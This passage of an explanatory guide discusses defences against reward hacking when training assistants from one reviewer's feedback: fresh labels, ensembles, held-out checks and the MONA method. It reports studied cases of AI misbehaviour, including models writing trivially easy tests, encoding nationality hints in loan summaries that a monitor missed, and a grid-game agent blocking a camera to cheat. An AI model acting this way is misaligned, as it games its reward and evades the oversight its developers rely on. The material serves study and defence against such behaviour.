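The most direct remedy is to pause training, have the reviewer label the policy's new outputs, and update the reward model before continuing. Christiano and colleagues had already seen Pong agents go wrong when all the labels came from the start of training.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a version in which the expert writes comments as well as scores. A strong language model acted as the expert. The policies were Qwen3-8B, which wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which planned AI safety experiments. In each case, the reward model was equal in strength to the policy. They measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 100% is the improvement from training directly on roughly 100,000 of the expert's own scores.

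| How the reward model learned from the expert | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't (training stopped when the expert's scores began to fall) | 8% | 39% |
| Comments turned into instructions in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer labels | About 35%, with 30 times fewer labels |
| Repeated fine-tuning on comments and scores | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer labels | 100%, with 10 times fewer labels |

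Training the reward model on fresh labels clearly helped. Putting the labels in the prompt helped with stories, but for experiment plans it did no better than the original prompt.

The expert's comments seem to matter too. A reward model trained only on the expert's scores was overoptimised within 200 training steps in every round, although it had plenty of data. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this model produced only a number, while the others reasoned in writing first. But comments alone worked as well as comments with scores, so a short written reason may well be more useful than a more precise rating.

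Labelling is still a lot of work for one person. The smallest fine-tuning runs for stories used 3,000 labels at the start and 1,500 more per round. If the editor took two minutes over each comment, the first batch alone would take 100 hours. Checking for overoptimisation takes less work. In the prompt-based runs, Ye and Benton had the expert score 100 new outputs after every 50 training steps and updated the reward model if the scores had clearly fallen. They found overoptimisation hard to reverse, so a team should also keep earlier versions of its policy.

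The same expert editor gave the labels and judged the results. Fresh labels from her can therefore correct the reward model's mistakes about what she prefers, but not her own mistakes. For example, if she is too ready to approve dates that are stated confidently, her new labels will keep rewarding them.

### Ensembles and separate checks

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points. Their scores tend to be close together on familiar kinds of draft and further apart on unfamiliar ones, so the team can treat a wide spread as a warning. Suppose three models score one draft 3.0, 2.8 and 0.4, and another 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. The first has the higher average, but a cautious team would compare the lowest scores and choose the second.

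Ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of one of several studies cited by Aouad and colleagues. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. Ensembles have a further weakness when there is only one reviewer, because all the models learn from the same person. If she always approves vague deadlines, the models will all rate them as acceptable.

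A separate quality check can catch errors she misses, provided it uses different information. For the email assistant, the software could compare every date with the production calendar and every fee with the contract. This would probably help more than asking another model whether the draft is good. Gu and colleagues' system for research ideas also relied more on its general quality judge than on its personal reward model.

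But a policy can learn to get round a check that is part of its training, as the booking chatbot did. The team should keep at least one check out of training and use it only to test the finished policy. If drafts keep passing the training checks but fail the held-out check more often, the policy is probably exploiting gaps in the training checks.

### Approving actions in advance

Another approach is to build approval-directed agents, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent chooses the action that its overseer would, after careful thought, rate most highly, instead of pursuing a goal by any means that succeeds. It would have no reason to carry out a plan that its overseer can't see the point of, but it would also pass up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

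Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows from it:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + a_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the immediate reward for step $i$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. MONA drops the later rewards and adds $a_i$, the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its outcome.

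Suppose the magazine's assistant first summarises a long email for the editor and then drafts a reply. Under ordinary training, a summary that leaves out an awkward question about fees gets credit later, when the editor approves a reply that ignores the question. Under MONA, the summary's reward depends only on the editor's judgement of the summary itself, so the assistant gains nothing by using one step to make the next easier to get approved.

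Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar case in which a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, and its programs did badly on proper tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its programs were better. In another experiment, a language model summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on them from the summary. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. Unlike MONA, ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor failed to detect the hints.

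MONA only removes the incentive for tricks that take several steps. Farquhar and colleagues say that it doesn't stop a chatbot from flattering the user in a single reply, and an agent trained this way still gains by making an action sound better than it is. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because it reduces performance and they thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

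MONA also depends on good approval, and a reward model trained on one reviewer only approximates that reviewer's approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied this in a small grid game where an agent should push one box into a hole but can earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original results, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training. With MONA it never cheated and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned model, the best version never cheated but completed the task only 11.9% of the time. It was also trained for only 1,536 steps instead of about a million. An agent that had learned so little of the game could hardly cheat, so we still don't know whether learned approval is safe.

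### Foresight or hindsight?

Approving in advance seems to conflict with the advice to ask the reviewer again once she knows the consequences, as in Liang and colleagues' experiment with shoppers. Asking again corrects mistakes she couldn't foresee, but it can also teach the policy to produce good-looking outcomes by means she wouldn't accept, which approving in advance prevents. Farquhar and colleagues, who discuss this conflict, found that the hints about nationality came back when they based approval of the loan summaries on the decisions a fixed copy of the model then made, even though the training was still short-sighted.

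Which risk is greater depends on how much the assistant can do between reviews. If it writes one email at a time, MONA adds little because each draft is a single step. Hindsight is more useful here, since the editor's main problem is that she can't predict how a freelancer will read "Friday". If the assistant searches the archive, negotiates with contributors and updates the calendar over several days, it might reach a good outcome through steps she would never have allowed, so approval in advance is safer.

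A team can get some of the benefits of rewarding approval and of rewarding outcomes by letting the editor learn from outcomes instead of using them in the reward. She applies what she learns when she judges drafts she hasn't yet sent, and the assistant learns rules such as "deadlines need dates" from those judgements. This is slower than rewarding outcomes, and an assistant that influences what she learns could still mislead her. But it gives her a chance to notice when a good result came from something she doesn't want repeated.
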